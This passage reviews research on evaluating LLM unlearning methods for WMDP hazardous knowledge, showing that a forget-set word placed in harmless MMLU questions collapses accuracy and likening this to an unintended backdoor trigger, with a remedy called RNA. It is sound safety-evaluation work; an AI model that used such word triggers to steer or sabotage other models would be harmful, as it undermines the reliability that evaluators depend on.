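Adding more multiple-choice tests does not solve the problem either, because RMU appears to do almost no harm on them. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, RMU changed Zephyr-7B's score by less than a point on each of eight tests other than MMLU. The largest loss on these tests was 9.4 points on CommonsenseQA, for DPO with the MSE retain loss.

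### One word from the forget set

A small change to the MMLU questions gives a different result. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's biology forget set. The right answer stayed the same and the new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have become slightly easier.

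When questions mixed hazardous and harmless content, RMU's accuracy on Zephyr-7B fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. The original model did not have this problem, so unlearning must have caused it. Thaker and colleagues conclude that testing the two kinds of content separately can miss such failures.

The random-perturbation paper repeats the test on Zephyr-7B with nine unlearning setups, pairing each preference-based method with the KL and the MSE retain loss in turn. Random Steering Vector (RSV) is a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activation instead of replacing it. The last column shows the effect of a remedy called Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). All figures are percentages.

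| Method | MMLU | MMLU with the forget word | Same test, after adding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |
| DPO + KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

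The original model gained 1.4 points, as expected, but every unlearned model lost accuracy. The three representation methods averaged 46.5% and the six preference-based ones 33.8%. A model that ignored the odd option and guessed among the other three would score about 33%, and four of the preference-based models did no better.

Ordinary MMLU scores barely reflect these failures. NPO with the KL loss scores nearly the same as RMU on ordinary MMLU, but 18 points lower once the forget word is present. The better retain loss depends on the method, since NPO did better with MSE and DPO did better with KL.

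### Why representation methods react to a word

RMU trains the model to move the activation of every token in a hazardous text towards the same target. The easiest way to do this is to associate words typical of those texts with the target. When one of those words appears in a history question, the trained layers move its activation towards the target too. The activations of later tokens depend on those of earlier ones, so the disturbance can reach the position where the model chooses its answer.

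The retain loss should prevent this, but it protects only words that appear in the retain set. Wikitext dates from 2016 and the virus got its name in 2020, so "SARS-CoV-2" cannot appear there, which makes it close to a worst case. A word common in both the forget and retain sets, such as "cell", would probably cause less trouble.

The random-perturbation paper compares the effect to a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data so that a chosen trigger makes a model misbehave. Here the forget set plays the part of the tampered data, and its typical words become triggers, although nobody intended them to. The paper models the trigger as random noise in the activations and derives its effect on the output:

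$$z_{\text{per}} = z + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \eta I) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top} J)$$

In this formula, z is the activation for the ordinary question, z_per is the activation when the question contains the forget word, and η is the variance of the noise. Δ is the resulting change in the model's output, and J measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in z. More noise makes the output more random, so a larger RMU target should make the model more fragile.

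An experiment supports that prediction. With the unlearning layer fixed at 7, accuracy on the altered MMLU questions tended to fall as RMU's constant c increased, and as β increased in Adaptive RMU. Ordinary MMLU therefore understates the harm from strong unlearning. Deeper layers need larger targets, which is a reason to prefer early ones.

The evidence for the noise model itself is weaker. A plot of the disturbances looks roughly normal and centred near zero, but it shows only two of thousands of directions. The derivation also assumes that the noise is small, which is doubtful for a word that can halve a model's accuracy.

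Preference-based methods have no target vector, but models trained with them can also learn to react to individual words. Lowering the probability of a hazardous passage also lowers the probability of the ordinary English that follows a word like "SARS-CoV-2" in that passage. The model may then learn to assign low probability to any text after such a word. This might explain why these methods do worse on average, although no experiment in the paper isolates that cause.

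RNA adds a little random noise to the reference model's activations on ordinary text during training, so that the unlearned model becomes less sensitive to small disturbances. It improved accuracy on the altered questions for all nine set-ups while leaving ordinary MMLU almost unchanged. The paper also estimates the probability that RNA cancels the forget word's effect on the loss:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert g_{\text{per}} \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

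Here ν is the variance of the added noise, and g and g_per are the gradients of the loss without and with the forget word. P is about 0.35 when the two variances are equal and the two gradients are equal, and it can never exceed one half. The theorem is therefore a weak guarantee, and the measured gains are better evidence for RNA.

RNA also has drawbacks. WMDP accuracy rose slightly, by up to 3.3 points for DPO with the MSE loss, and the treated models appeared to relearn the hazardous knowledge faster.

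### What a fair report of capability would contain

A capability report on WMDP should give the original model's score on every test, so readers can see what changed. Besides average MMLU, it should list scores for virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science separately. It should include at least one test in which the model writes answers that a program can check, such as GSM8K, and one conversation test, such as MT-Bench. It should also repeat MMLU with words from the forget set in the wrong options, preferably several from both biology and cybersecurity.

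No major comparison covers all of this. The table shows what the main ones include beyond average MMLU.

| Comparison | Neighbouring subjects | Written answers | Forget words in harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Four, with exact scores | MT-Bench | No |
| Che and colleagues | No | MT-Bench | No |
| Fan, Wang and colleagues | No | GSM8K and IFEval | No |
| *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* | Two, in a chart | Main results are multiple-choice | Yes |

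Li and colleagues come closest to showing what a single method loses, because they published the subject scores that are unfavourable to RMU. Their comparison of four methods on Zephyr-7B is also the only one in the table with exact scores for neighbouring subjects, though it includes none of the newer methods. Fan, Wang and colleagues offer the best evidence on writing, but they report exact GSM8K and IFEval scores for only two methods on one model.

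Most of the missing results would take little work to add. A team that has run MMLU already has the score for each subject, and the forget-word test needs only one substitution per question. GSM8K takes longer because the model has to write out every solution, but NPO's score fell to zero on it.
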